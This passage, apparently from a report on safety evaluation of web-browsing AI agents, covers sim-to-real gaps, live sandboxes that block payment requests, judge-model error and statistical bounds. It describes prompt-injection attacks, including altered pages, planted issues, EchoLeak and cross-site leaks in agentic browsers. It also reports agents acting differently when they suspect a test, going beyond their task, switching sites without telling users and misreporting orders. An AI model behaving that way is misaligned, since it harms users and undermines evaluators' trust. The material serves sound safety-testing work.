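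The simulator, WebWorld-14B, also affects the attack because it tends to soften or leave out requests that would look implausible on a real page. It included only about 72% to 81% of the injections that Kimi-K3 specified. This keeps the attacks realistic, but some low success rates could be due to attacks that never appeared.

### Measuring the gap

Robotics researchers have long had to deal with machines that work in a simulator and fail outside it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply their definition to AI agents. For an agent π,

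G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π)

where ψ_s is its score in simulation and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in the real setting. If ψ is a success rate, a positive gap means the simulation was too optimistic. If ψ is a rate of harm, a negative gap is the dangerous one, because the agent does more harm in reality than in the test.

*AdvSim2Real* reports scores of 74.89% in the simulator and 25.56% in the browser before training. The difference of 49 percentage points isn't G, because a judge produced the simulator score and a strict check produced the browser score. Comparing individual runs is more useful. Before training, 51.8% of runs passed only in the simulator and 23.1% passed in both settings, so more than two-thirds of the simulator's successes failed in the browser. After the first stage, a little under half of the simulator's successes did.

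Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four sources: what the agent observes (observation), how its actions work (action), how the environment changes in response (transition), and how the evaluator scores the result (reward).

| Source of the gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The page the agent sees | Replica pages are often simpler than commercial ones |
| Action | What happens to the command the agent gives | WebWorld-14B tolerated malformed commands that the browser rejected |
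| Transition | How the site changes afterwards | WebWorld-14B can display a value that the agent never entered |
| Reward | What earns a pass | The judge in *AdvSim2Real* can accept a wrong calculation |

Before training, the agent gave at least one malformed command in 132 of its 450 browser runs, compared with 67 of 450 after the first stage. Part of its improvement in the browser may therefore come from learning to write valid commands rather than from better judgement about the form.

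Hand-built replicas avoid much of the action gap because the agent works in an ordinary browser. They also have a smaller reward gap when the evaluator can check the database. Their main weaknesses are in observation and transition. For example, no other customers are buying seats on a replica rail site, a replica bank never asks for a verification code, and the connection rarely fails. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) confirms that a site can recognise agents by the traces they leave, so live sites may also show agents pages that no replica includes.

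Evaluators can study these weaknesses within the simulator by changing one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues give an example from agents that call software tools. When researchers switched the user's request from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, often because it filled in details in Chinese where the tool expected English. *TimeWarp* similarly varies website designs, and *WAREX* introduces network faults. If an agent's rate of harm hardly changes under such variations, evaluators have more reason to expect a similar rate elsewhere, but only for the kinds of difference they tested.

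### When an agent can tell that the site is fake

Replicas often contain clues that they aren't real. One WASP attack tries to change the user's email address to "test@footest.com", and the default title of its planted GitLab issue is "A note from a gentleman thief". An agent that notices such clues may behave differently than it would on a real site.

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running on GPT-4o ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. They ran each request three times on mock-up sites and three times on the real sites. They used the same measures in both settings, so the difference between the settings can be calculated for each measure.

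| Outcome | Mock-up sites | Real sites | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused and stopped | 53.3% | 10.0% | +43.3 |
| Refused at some point but still acted | 0.0% | 23.3% | −23.3 |
| Never refused | 46.7% | 66.7% | −20.0 |
| Completed the harmful request | 33.3% | 3.3% | +30.0 |

The agent refused harmful requests more often on the mock-ups than on the real sites, but it also completed them more often. On the real sites it refused outright in only three of 30 runs, and Chiang and colleagues think it completed so few requests because the pages were too complex for it. An evaluator who counted only completed harm would therefore have mistaken incompetence for safety, as in the earlier cases, and the result for a more capable agent could be much worse.

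The agent refused more often on the mock-ups than on the real sites. Chiang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because models are more willing to help with harmful requests that seem fictional, and the agent did describe one page in its reasoning as "a mock-up of a Gmail interface". Errors on the real sites may have mattered more, since the agent sometimes refused, ran into a problem such as a failed login, and then started working on the request again.

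The experiment can't isolate the effect of suspicion. The jailbreak text added to the requests described the agent as being in a sandbox where its actions wouldn't affect anyone, a claim that is easier to believe on a mock-up than on the real Gmail. With only ten requests, the size of the differences is also uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that suspecting a test can make an agent bolder. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreates an incident involving OpenAI's agents, reports that the tested agents often wrote that they thought they were in an evaluation. One of them, GLM 5.2, concluded that it was facing an artificial test of its abilities and then tried creative workarounds that went beyond its task. The researchers think this awareness probably affected their results but wasn't the main cause of the behaviour. An agent might take liberties if it thinks the test is a puzzle, but be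 unusually careful if it thinks the test is about safety.

An evaluator could measure this on the replica rail site by running the same tasks on two otherwise identical copies, one with realistic names, addresses and reviews and one with obvious signs of a test. The evaluator should compare what the agents do as well as what they write, because an agent may act on a suspicion that never appears in its reasoning.

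## Tests on real websites with harmful actions blocked

An evaluator who worries that a replica looks fake can test the agent on the real website. The fares, pop-ups and bot checks are then genuine, but the agent could also make a real payment by clicking "Pay now". A live-sandbox test therefore has to let the agent do everything except the action that would cause harm.

### Stopping one request

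When a customer clicks "Pay now", the browser sends the rail company's server an HTTP request, a message containing the details of the order. The server doesn't charge the card until the request arrives, so an evaluator who blocks it can let the agent click the real button. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test agents on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including food orders, job applications and appointments.

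An annotator first completes each task in a browser that records the session, identifies the request that would carry out the action, and notes its destination, type and required details. The agent then attempts the same task on the same site, using a fresh browser and an invented person's name, address, email account and payment card. Software attached to the browser compares every outgoing request with the annotator's description. When one matches, the software saves a copy and blocks it from reaching the website. All other requests go through, so the agent faces the real login page and the real checks on what it types.

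On the rail site, the saved copy would show which train the agent had chosen and whether the total was £54 or £61.50. The copy is better evidence than the agent's own account. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that both items in a food order were correct, but its request lacked the basket's ID and wouldn't have produced an order.

Zhang and colleagues checked the blocking on the 153 human runs. It stopped every committing request those runs reached and didn't interfere with ordinary page loads. They also examined 177,687 other requests from the agents' runs, all of types that can change data on a server. Nearly all were for advert tracking, bot checks or fetching data. They inspected the 464 that contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and none committed an irreversible action. This is good evidence that the agents didn't place orders by accident, although the search could have missed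 a harmful request with an uninformative name.

Each filter blocks one request on one site, but agents sometimes switch to another site. Some that couldn't use Uber Eats switched to DoorDash without telling the user, and one turned a rental application on Zillow into a contact message on a different property site. A filter for Zillow's request wouldn't block that message.

Some payment tasks have no request to block. According to the project's documentation, as indexed in Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*, these tasks use a placeholder that matches no request, and the session continues until time runs out. The fake card is then the main safeguard against a real purchase, and it might not be enough on a site that lets customers order now and pay later.

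### Scores, and how much the harness matters

In the original results, from April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, the most of the eight models tested. On 68 tasks, all eight models failed. A month later, the project published scores on the same tasks with a different harness, Hermes.

| Model | OpenClaw harness, April 2026 | Hermes harness, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 61.4% |
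| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 gained more than 23 percentage points without any change to the model. Changes in the websites may explain some of the gain, but the harness is probably the main reason.

A second set of 130 tasks, on 63 platforms according to TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, is scored in two stages. A program checks whether the agent's final request matches the expected one, then a judge model checks whether the request's contents fulfil the user's instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in May 2026. Its final request matched on 54.6% of tasks, and it passed 44.6% with a lenient judge that accepts ambiguous details, or 24.6% with a strict judge that rejects them. GLM-5.1 passed 34.6% with Hermes and the lenient judge, but none of the 130 with OpenClaw, which looks more like the result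 of a faulty set-up than a weak model.

### What the method has to leave out

The method works only if a single request commits the action. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded tasks that involved several irreversible steps, paid subscriptions, real payments without a safe place to stop, or account changes they couldn't contain. They also left out sites that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone.

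Suppose the user wants to move the Edinburgh trip to Saturday, and the rail site requires customers to cancel the old ticket before buying a new one. Blocking the cancellation ends the test before the agent has to find a replacement, but allowing it cancels a real ticket. The task matters for safety because an agent could cancel the old ticket and then find that Saturday's trains are full, leaving the user without a ticket.

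Other tests fill some of these gaps. For example, WebSP-Eval covers changes to account settings on live sites, but it also leaves out banks and sites with two-factor authentication.

Even on the tasks that remain, the test ends when the evaluator blocks the request, so the evaluator can't learn whether the agent would report the purchase accurately, notice a mistake in time to cancel it, or pay again because no confirmation had arrived. Blocking the order also doesn't prevent earlier disclosures, because some checkout pages send the customer's details to the server before the final click. That is harmless with an invented customer, but an agent could give away a real person's data without ever making the request that the evaluator is set to block.

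A low rate of harmful final requests is therefore evidence only about what the agent tries to submit on tasks with one dangerous step, not about longer sequences or what the agent does afterwards.

### When caution counts as failure

ClawBench measures task success, and its rules discourage some kinds of caution. The instructions give the agent full permission to act and tell it not to ask for confirmation. When a task requires payment, the judge fails an agent that doesn't click the payment button.

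Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step without submitting. Zhang and colleagues inspected 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs by hand and found that seven ended just before the final action. Some of these agents may have stalled, and in one case the record ended while the agent was typing an address. But a product designed to ask before every purchase, as OpenAI's Operator was, would fail because it stopped to ask, and a developer could raise its score by removing that safeguard.

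A run can also pass despite a mistake that matters to the user. On a task for the charity Make-A-Wish, the judge passed a run in which the agent entered a made-up phone number. Zhang and colleagues released the recordings, so safety researchers could count such errors without running agents on the live sites again.

### Judge models and rare harms

Tests on live sites often use a judge model to determine whether each run succeeded, because the right answer can change from day to day and paying people to review long recordings is expensive.

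Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web after finding that many Mind2Web tasks no longer worked. It has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In their 2025 results, human reviewers judged that Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, although developers had reported success rates near 90% on the easier WebVoyager tasks.

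Scores have risen a lot since then. In April 2026, the best result listed on Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard was Browser Use Cloud's 97.0%. A Princeton leaderboard for the same benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, has paused adding new models while its maintainers work on measuring reliability. Most of the benchmark's tasks involve finding information rather than submitting it, so even a 97% score is little evidence of how safely an agent handles a payment.

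The benchmark's judge, WebJudge, uses a model to list the task's requirements, pick out the screenshots that seem relevant to them, and decide whether the agent met them all. It agreed with human reviewers on about 85% of runs. Its scores also depend on which model it uses. Claude Computer Use 3.7 got 59.7% when the judge ran on GPT-4o and 47.3% when it ran on o4-mini. More recently, Steel.dev has listed an agent called Navigator at 78.7% when judged by people and 64.7% when judged by WebJudge.

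Choosing screenshots by their relevance to the task is a particular problem for safety. If the agent agrees to share the user's data while buying the right ticket, the judge may discard the only screenshot that shows the agreement.

ClawBench has similar agreement figures, and they look better than they are. Its judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93.46% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's, which leaves 23 disagreements in GPT-5.4's 153 runs. The judge passed 10 of those runs and the human passed 13, so if the published figures are right, they didn't agree on a single success. The agreement rate was still high because both marked the other 130 runs as failures.

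The same thing can happen with harm, which ought to be rarer still. Let h be the true rate of harm, f the share of harmless runs that the judge wrongly flags, and m the share of harmful runs that it misses. The reported rate is

r = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

Suppose that 5 of 1,000 ticket bookings end in an unwanted purchase, and that the judge is equally likely to be wrong about harmful and harmless runs.

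| Judge's error rate | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Reported rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3 | 149.3 | 15.4% |
| 5% | 4.8 | 49.8 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.6% |

When the judge has a 15% error rate, nearly all the reported harm is judge error. If an update doubled the true rate of harm from 0.5% to 1%, the reported rate would rise only from 15.4% to 15.7%, which is less than the usual random variation between two batches of 1,000 runs.

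In principle, an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

h = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

But the corrected rate depends heavily on f. If the evaluator estimates f at 14% when it is 15%, the corrected rate is 1.9%, almost four times the true rate. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 490,000 runs that people had already labelled harmless.

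A judge that looks for one well-defined harm may be far more accurate than 85%, since task success is often a matter of interpretation. To detect a purchase above the user's limit, an evaluator doesn't need a judge, because a short program can read the total from the blocked request. This is perhaps the greatest advantage of request blocking for safety work, but it depends on having a request to read. The eight ClawBench models passed about 215 runs, and the software blocked a request in only 111 of all 1,224 runs. The judge therefore had to rely on other evidence in nearly half of the passes, if not more.

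For harms that no program can recognise, people can review the runs that the judge flags. In the example above, they would check 154 runs instead of 1,000 and remove most of the false alarms, but they would not see the harmful runs that the judge missed. People also disagree. Akkil and colleagues wrote detailed rules for judging success on live tasks, and their annotators still disagreed on about 4% of judgements.

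### Attacks during live browsing

Testing injections by posting a malicious review on a live site could expose other people's agents to it. Zhao and Cui (2026), in *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation*, avoid this risk with ClawTrap, a tool that sits between an OpenClaw agent and the web and alters pages before they reach the agent. It can replace a page, add a pop-up or change selected text, and only the researchers' own agent receives the altered version.

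In the first of two demonstrations, the agent had to report what was on the BBC's homepage but received a fabricated news page. GPT-5-mini summarised the false headlines as news, while GPT-5.4 noticed that the page didn't look like the BBC's normal homepage, suspected interference and suggested checking another source. In the second, a fake warning appeared on top of Google's real homepage. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 recognised that the warning didn't belong there, but GPT-5-nano described the page without raising concern.

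Two demonstrations are too few to establish an attack success rate, and neither required the agent to spend money or disclose anything. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so an outsider would usually have to compromise the user's device or network settings before altering pages in this way. ClawTrap is probably more useful as a test method than as evidence of a common threat. An evaluator could use the same approach to add revised injections to a live page without exposing anyone else to them. This would show how much using a live page changes the results of an adaptive attack.

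### Testing the browser as well as the model

Companies now build agents into browsers, where the user may already be logged in to a bank or an email account. Ordinary browsers enforce the *same-origin policy*, a rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another's pages. For example, a malicious site open in one tab can't read the user's balance from a bank's site open in another.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined what happens to this rule when an agent can see both pages. The two University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers in January and February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They built small test sites on separate domains and gave each agent tasks such as summarising pages, reading other tabs and filling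 in forms.

Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode all read content that a page had embedded from a different website. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without Agent Mode read no embedded content, even from the page's own website. Only Edge freely read several tabs from different sites at once.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner got the agent in Atlas's Agent Mode to pass information from one test site to another, which the same-origin policy should prevent. They didn't carry out the full attack on Chrome, Claude for Chrome or Comet, but found that the conditions for it were present if an injection succeeded. Keeping websites' information separate in these products therefore depends partly on how well the model resists injections, and adaptive tests suggest that many models resist them poorly.

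OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. The objection is fair regarding how easily someone could exploit the flaw, since the researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated injections. It is less relevant to whether the browser would stop the data once an injection had worked.

The tests measured what each agent did, not everything it could do. An agent might ignore embedded content because the browser never supplies it, as in Firefox, or because its model has learned not to use it. A better attack could make the agent use the content only in the second case. ChatGPT without Agent Mode sometimes included embedded content in early trials but never in the main tests, so the researchers suspected that the model was leaving it out. The results describe versions from early 2026, and these products change quickly.

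*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that existing agentic browsers often break the same-origin policy, even when nobody is attacking them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several products, including some that leak data between sites.

These studies can show with one convincing demonstration that a product has a dangerous flaw, but they can't show how often the flaw harms users. They are still valuable because developers may publish little themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented third-party safety testing for Comet, even though Comet acts without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent uses for sensitive operations.

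A snapshot test of the model would miss most of this. The flaw is in what the browser lets the agent read and do across sites, and a saved page doesn't include a second site where the user is logged in.

### Changing tasks and changing websites

The main drawback of using live sites is that the test keeps changing. Akkil and colleagues had two annotators examine all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found 11 kinds of problem with the tasks or how researchers had run them. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that had passed or soon would. Some research teams moved the dates forward by eight months, and others didn't say what they had done. The new date affects a task's difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it.

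Some of the wording also left it unclear what the agent was allowed to do. One task asked the agent to "book a highly-rated hotel" in Paris, but the evaluators only wanted it to find one. An agent that booked a room would have followed the instruction but done more than the evaluators wanted. If a safety test used the same wording, its results couldn't show whether the agent had disobeyed or the task was badly written.

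Akkil and colleagues rewrote the tasks to name the website and set the dates automatically, for example 20 days after the test. Operator scored 68.6% on the revised benchmark, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Even with better instructions, the websites can still change between runs.

ClawBench reports that two runs of the same model, with the same judge, scored within two percentage points of each other on the newer tasks. That is encouraging, but the average score can stay the same while the agent fails on different tasks each time. Two runs close together in time also can't show how much the sites will change over six months.

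### Agents that never get through the door

Bot checks are another weakness of live tests because they can cause false clearances. Zhang and colleagues inspected 26 failed Sonnet 4.6 runs and found that eight had run into a bot check. Agents are easy to detect. In ClawBench, they left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and didn't move the mouse.

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, tested eight browser agents against four widely used bot defences on websites they had built themselves. They found that whether an agent got through often depended less on its ability than on the browser and account it was using. A rejected agent could get through in a different browser environment with the same model.

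A test browser can differ greatly from a customer's browser in ways that matter for safety. ClawBench starts every run with no cookies or history. A customer may run the same agent in a browser they have used for years, where they are already logged in. There, the agent may easily reach a checkout that it never reached in the test.

Ousat and colleagues also looked for four major bot-defence services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786, or about 10%. The true share is probably higher, because sites often put these checks on login and payment pages, which are also the pages that matter most for safety.

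Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong bot protection, while ClawBench counts an agent that can't pass a bot check as having failed. Neither approach is ideal for a safety test, because leaving sites out makes the sample less representative and counting blocked runs as harmless makes the agent look safer than it is. An evaluator should report blocked runs separately and calculate the rate of harm among the runs that reached the dangerous page.

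That leaves much smaller samples. The 111 blocked requests in ClawBench come to about 14 per model. An agent that made a harmful request on 10% of such occasions would still have a 23% chance of making none in 14. Larger tests are possible but expensive. It would take 1,500 bookings to have a good chance of seeing the rare £600 mistake in the earlier example. At Sonnet 4.6's average of $7.51 per task, that would cost more than $11,000 for one version of one agent.

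### Obligations to people outside the test

Live testing also affects people who never agreed to take part. An agent that puts the last £54 seat in its basket may make it unavailable to real customers for ten minutes, even if the evaluator blocks the payment. Agents in ClawBench can also register accounts with disposable email addresses, and the website's owner has to store or remove those accounts.

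Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to respect website policies and avoid heavy automated traffic. Under their scoring rules, however, an agent that meets a CAPTCHA should try to solve it, which conflicts slightly with this advice. One agent spent part of its run writing a program to solve one instead of doing the user's task. An evaluator could avoid the conflict by asking the site's owner for permission and a test account, though owners who agree may not be typical.

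People disagree about which rules agents should follow when they visit websites. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant and needn't follow a site's rules for automated crawlers, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. Evaluators must also decide whether their agents will follow crawler rules and identify themselves, and this can affect the pages the agents receive.

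Security tests need more care because a planted attack can harm other visitors. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own websites and accounts, and Zhao and Cui changed only the traffic to their own agents. Both approaches reduce realism somewhat, but neither puts anyone else's data at risk.

### Records of what agents encounter

Developers can also study the records of agents that people already use. They can learn which tasks users delegate, which pages agents visit and what happens after a purchase, including complaints and refunds that no sandbox will produce.

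*RealClawBench* (2026) turns such records into repeatable tests. It starts from sessions in which people used OpenClaw for software work, such as editing files and running commands. Each test has a written instruction, a cleaned copy of the starting files, and a program that checks the result. The researchers kept only sessions where they could work out what the user wanted, rebuild the starting point, check the outcome and publish the material safely.

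Those filters are sensible for building a benchmark, but they make the remaining sessions unrepresentative. Benchmark builders often leave out sessions with unclear requests or private data, either of which could make harm more likely. A rate of harm calculated from the remaining sessions might therefore be well below the rate in actual use.

*BrowseSafe++* also doesn't show how common attacks are on the web. Chen and colleagues kept 5.3% of a set of pages that already looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't mean that one in 19 pages on the web contains an attack. The final dataset's even split between attacked pages and their clean twins doesn't measure prevalence either.

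Google's search of Common Crawl is closer to a prevalence study, since it covered a large archive that nobody had selected for attacks. But Google searched only for known patterns, and an archive of public pages isn't a sample of what agents read. Agents may spend more of their time on shopping sites and in private inboxes, and Common Crawl doesn't contain the inboxes.

To estimate how often agents encounter attacks, researchers would need a random sample of the pages agents visit, taken before any filtering for suspicious content. They would also have to check the detector's results by hand. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, a sample of 100,000 pages would include about ten, and people could separate these from BrowseSafe-Guard's roughly 1,350 false alarms in a few days. They should also read a random selection of the pages the detector passed, since it would most likely miss unfamiliar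 kinds of attack.

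## How to reason from test results to a safety claim

Deciding whether an agent is safe to release takes more than knowing how often agents encounter attacks. "Safe" can mean several things, and a test can be good evidence for one and almost useless for another. Suppose an agent buys 300 train tickets on a replica rail site and never overpays. Its developer might conclude that it is safer than a rival, that it rarely overpays, or that customers can trust it with their cards. These conclusions depend on quite different assumptions about how the replica compares with the live web.

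### Five claims

| Claim | Inference from the test | What must also be true on the live web |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fail in this way | It failed at least once | The conditions that caused the failure also occur in real use |
| Agent A is safer than agent B on this test | A did less harm on the same tasks | The two agents keep the same order |
| The failure rate is below p under stated conditions | Few or no runs failed | Real sessions resemble the test runs |
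| The agent withstands attackers with a stated budget | A search with that budget found few or no working attacks | Real attackers with that budget don't search better |
| The risk in deployment is acceptable | The estimated harm is below an agreed limit | The estimates hold for real users, and the limit is reasonable |

A single demonstration can be enough to show that an agent can fail. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The flaw was worth fixing even if it affected only one user in a million.

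A comparison of two agents is easy to defend if it is limited to the test, because both agents faced the same tasks, but people often leave out that limit. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 against fixed injections but much less safe once the attacker could revise them, so the first result, though accurate for that test, was misleading about safety on the web.

A claim about a failure rate has to come with its conditions, including the model, the harness, the safeguards, the websites and the kinds of request. A claim about attackers also has to include the details specified in an adaptive test.

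Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a question of values. Tests can help estimate how many customers will lose money, but they can't settle how many losses are tolerable, or whether the customers or the developer should pay for them.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose an evaluator thinks the rail agent is equally likely to never overpay or to overpay on 1% of bookings. A single overpayment would rule out "never", but one correct purchase lowers the probability of the 1% rate only from 50% to 49.7%. That probability is still about 27% after 100 correct purchases and about 5% after 300.

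An agent can also pass a test for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a bot check that blocks it or a mistake by the judge model. There are fewer such explanations for a harmful action that the evaluator can confirm in the order record.

Failures can still mislead. For example, a test may count a harmless click as a failure because it doesn't match a recording. Before relying on a failure, the evaluator should read the record and consider whether a safeguard in the real product, such as a confirmation prompt, would have stopped it. One failure is also weak evidence of how often the agent would fail, especially if an attacker needed 64 attempts to cause it.

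### What a clean record allows

If an agent fails in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Sessions without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
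|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A test of 300 purchases with no overpayments is compatible with 10,000 overpayments in a million sessions. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A single failure in n sessions raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, which for 300 sessions is a rise from 1% to 1.6%.

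The number of trials has to be counted in the same unit as the safety claim. A test of 300 sessions with 40 steps each contains 12,000 steps, but only 300 trials of whether a customer gets through a session safely, because errors compound over a long task.

The bound also assumes that the developer didn't pick the agent because of its clean record. An agent that fails in 5% of sessions has about a 5% chance of completing 60 sessions without a failure. If a developer tries 20 versions with this failure rate, there is about a 61% chance that at least one has a clean record. The developer should test the chosen version again on new tasks before quoting a bound.

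### Repeated pages and websites

An evaluator who tests an agent on the same page 300 times learns a lot about that page but little about others. Testing many tasks on a few websites has the same problem to a lesser degree, because errors can cluster by site.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If each website has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of runs on the same site, then

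effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 300 clean runs, with 30 on each of ten websites. It uses the exact bound because 3/n is slightly too high for small samples.

| Correlation within a website | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test in which every run passed, because it gives no information about whether failures cluster. The estimate has to come from a similar test in which some runs failed. Without one, the cautious choice is to count websites instead of runs.

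In a browser test by Anthropic, successful attacks were clustered in a few environments. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes 110 test environments with ten attack attempts in each. With the safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. If each attempt had been equally and independently likely to succeed, about 26 environments would have had at least one success, but only ten did.

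With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. Treating them as independent would give an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate per attempt. Counting the 110 environments instead gives about 2.7%, which is a better bound on the share of new environments of this kind where an attack might succeed within ten attempts. This bound still assumes that the 110 are a random sample of some larger group, but Anthropic selected them, so it doesn't apply to web pages in general.

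Adding websites to the test therefore usually helps more than repeating runs on the same ones. Repeated runs still help find failures that happen only occasionally on a particular page.

### Exposure, success and loss

To get from a test result to the risk in deployment, an evaluator can split the average loss into three parts:

Expected loss per session = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure) × average loss when harm occurs

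An agent is exposed to an injection when it reads a page containing an attack, and to an accidental overpayment when it reaches a checkout with an unwanted charge. Most controlled tests measure only how often the agent fails once exposed. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, the agent always encounters the attack. That is a sensible way to measure resistance, but it doesn't measure how often customers would encounter an attack.

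Suppose an agent has a million sessions a week, an attack succeeds in 1% of the sessions exposed to it, and each success costs the user £200.

| | Ordinary week | Attack on a popular website |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions exposed | 0.01% | 1% |
| Sessions exposed | 100 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks | 1 | 100 |
| Total loss | £200 | £20,000 |

The agent is equally resistant in both weeks, but the loss is 100 times as large in the second. A developer who halved the attack success rate would prevent much less of the loss than one who quickly learned that the website was dangerous and blocked it.

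The parts also affect one another. If attacks start to make money, more people will plant them, preferring pages where the agent can do something valuable. An exposure rate measured in a year with few attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the next year. Average losses can also hide rare disasters, so a developer should estimate payments, deletions and leaks of personal data separately.

Qi and colleagues argue that developers should assess agents as whole systems, not only by their final answers. Different safeguards act on the three parts: a block on suspicious websites reduces exposure, a better model reduces the chance of harm after exposure, and a refund or a spending limit reduces the loss. A test of the model alone would not cover the website block or the limits on loss.

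### When simulated passes failed in a real home

Evaluators can also measure directly how often a pass in a cheap test turns into a failure in a more realistic one. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this with smart-home devices. They define false clearance risk as

P(fails in the real setting | passes in simulation)

The simulation gap compares average scores, whereas this measure follows individual passes. It therefore shows which of them can be trusted.

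Zhan and colleagues ran matching commands in a simulator called SimuHome and in a real home with smart lights. In the home, they used a camera to check the lights independently of the home's software, but only after confirming that its images could distinguish "on" from "off" in that day's light. If the images couldn't, they counted the result as missing, not as a pass. The simulator passed all 240 main light trials. The number of failures in the home depended on the definition of success.

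| Definition of success | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
|---|---|
| The change is in place when the command reports that it has finished | 240 of 240 |
| The software's record of the light is right at the chosen moment | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the right state at the chosen moment | 42 of 240 |
| The light is in the right state after it has had time to settle | 0 of 240 |

The failures on camera came from commands to turn a light off, when the check followed within a quarter of a second. The lights did go off, but they took longer than that. An evaluator who checked only the settled state would have found no problem.

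Web agents can face a similar delay. An agent moving a trip to Saturday might cancel the old ticket, see "Cancelled" on the screen and immediately buy a new one. If the rail company's server then rejects the cancellation, the user has two tickets. A replica that cancels instantly would not reveal this problem, so the evaluator has to state when the result must be true and what evidence will confirm it.

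Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They grouped their earlier trials by the definition of success, the type of command and the path the command took through the home's system. For a group with k failures among n cleared trials, they predicted a risk of (k + ½)/(n + 1), so even a group with no failures in 20 cleared trials has a predicted risk of 2.4%.

They tested these predictions on a new arrangement, in which opening a door switched a lamp on or off. Here the passes came from the home's own software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. In all eleven sessions, which comprised 132 trials, the predictions beat a simpler method that used only the path and the timing of the check. But a detailed record of how long each device took to respond beat them in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting. When conditions are stable, evaluators may be better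 off just measuring the particular product carefully.

A second simulator didn't help, because it agreed with the first on every case that both could judge and missed the same failures in the home. Similarly, if two replica sites both leave out delayed cancellations, a web agent that passes on both may have passed only one meaningful test.

The 17.5% failure rate on camera is no guide to how often a web agent's simulated passes would fail. The main results come from lights in one home, where the failures were harmless and brief. Nobody was attacking the system, and it had no equivalent of a website that redesigns its checkout or treats agents differently from people. In an office and a second home, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in the software's record or the settled state, but the cameras there couldn't reliably show changes that took less than a second.

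The method is easier to transfer than the numbers. An evaluator could randomly sample tasks that an agent passed on a replica, repeat them in a live sandbox, and check the results with evidence the agent can't influence, such as the blocked order request. If 6 of 200 passes failed live, the false clearance risk would be 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. To estimate the total rate of harm, the evaluator would also have to repeat some runs that failed on the replica, because some might be harmless on the live site.

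### Correcting cheap scores with a few real ones

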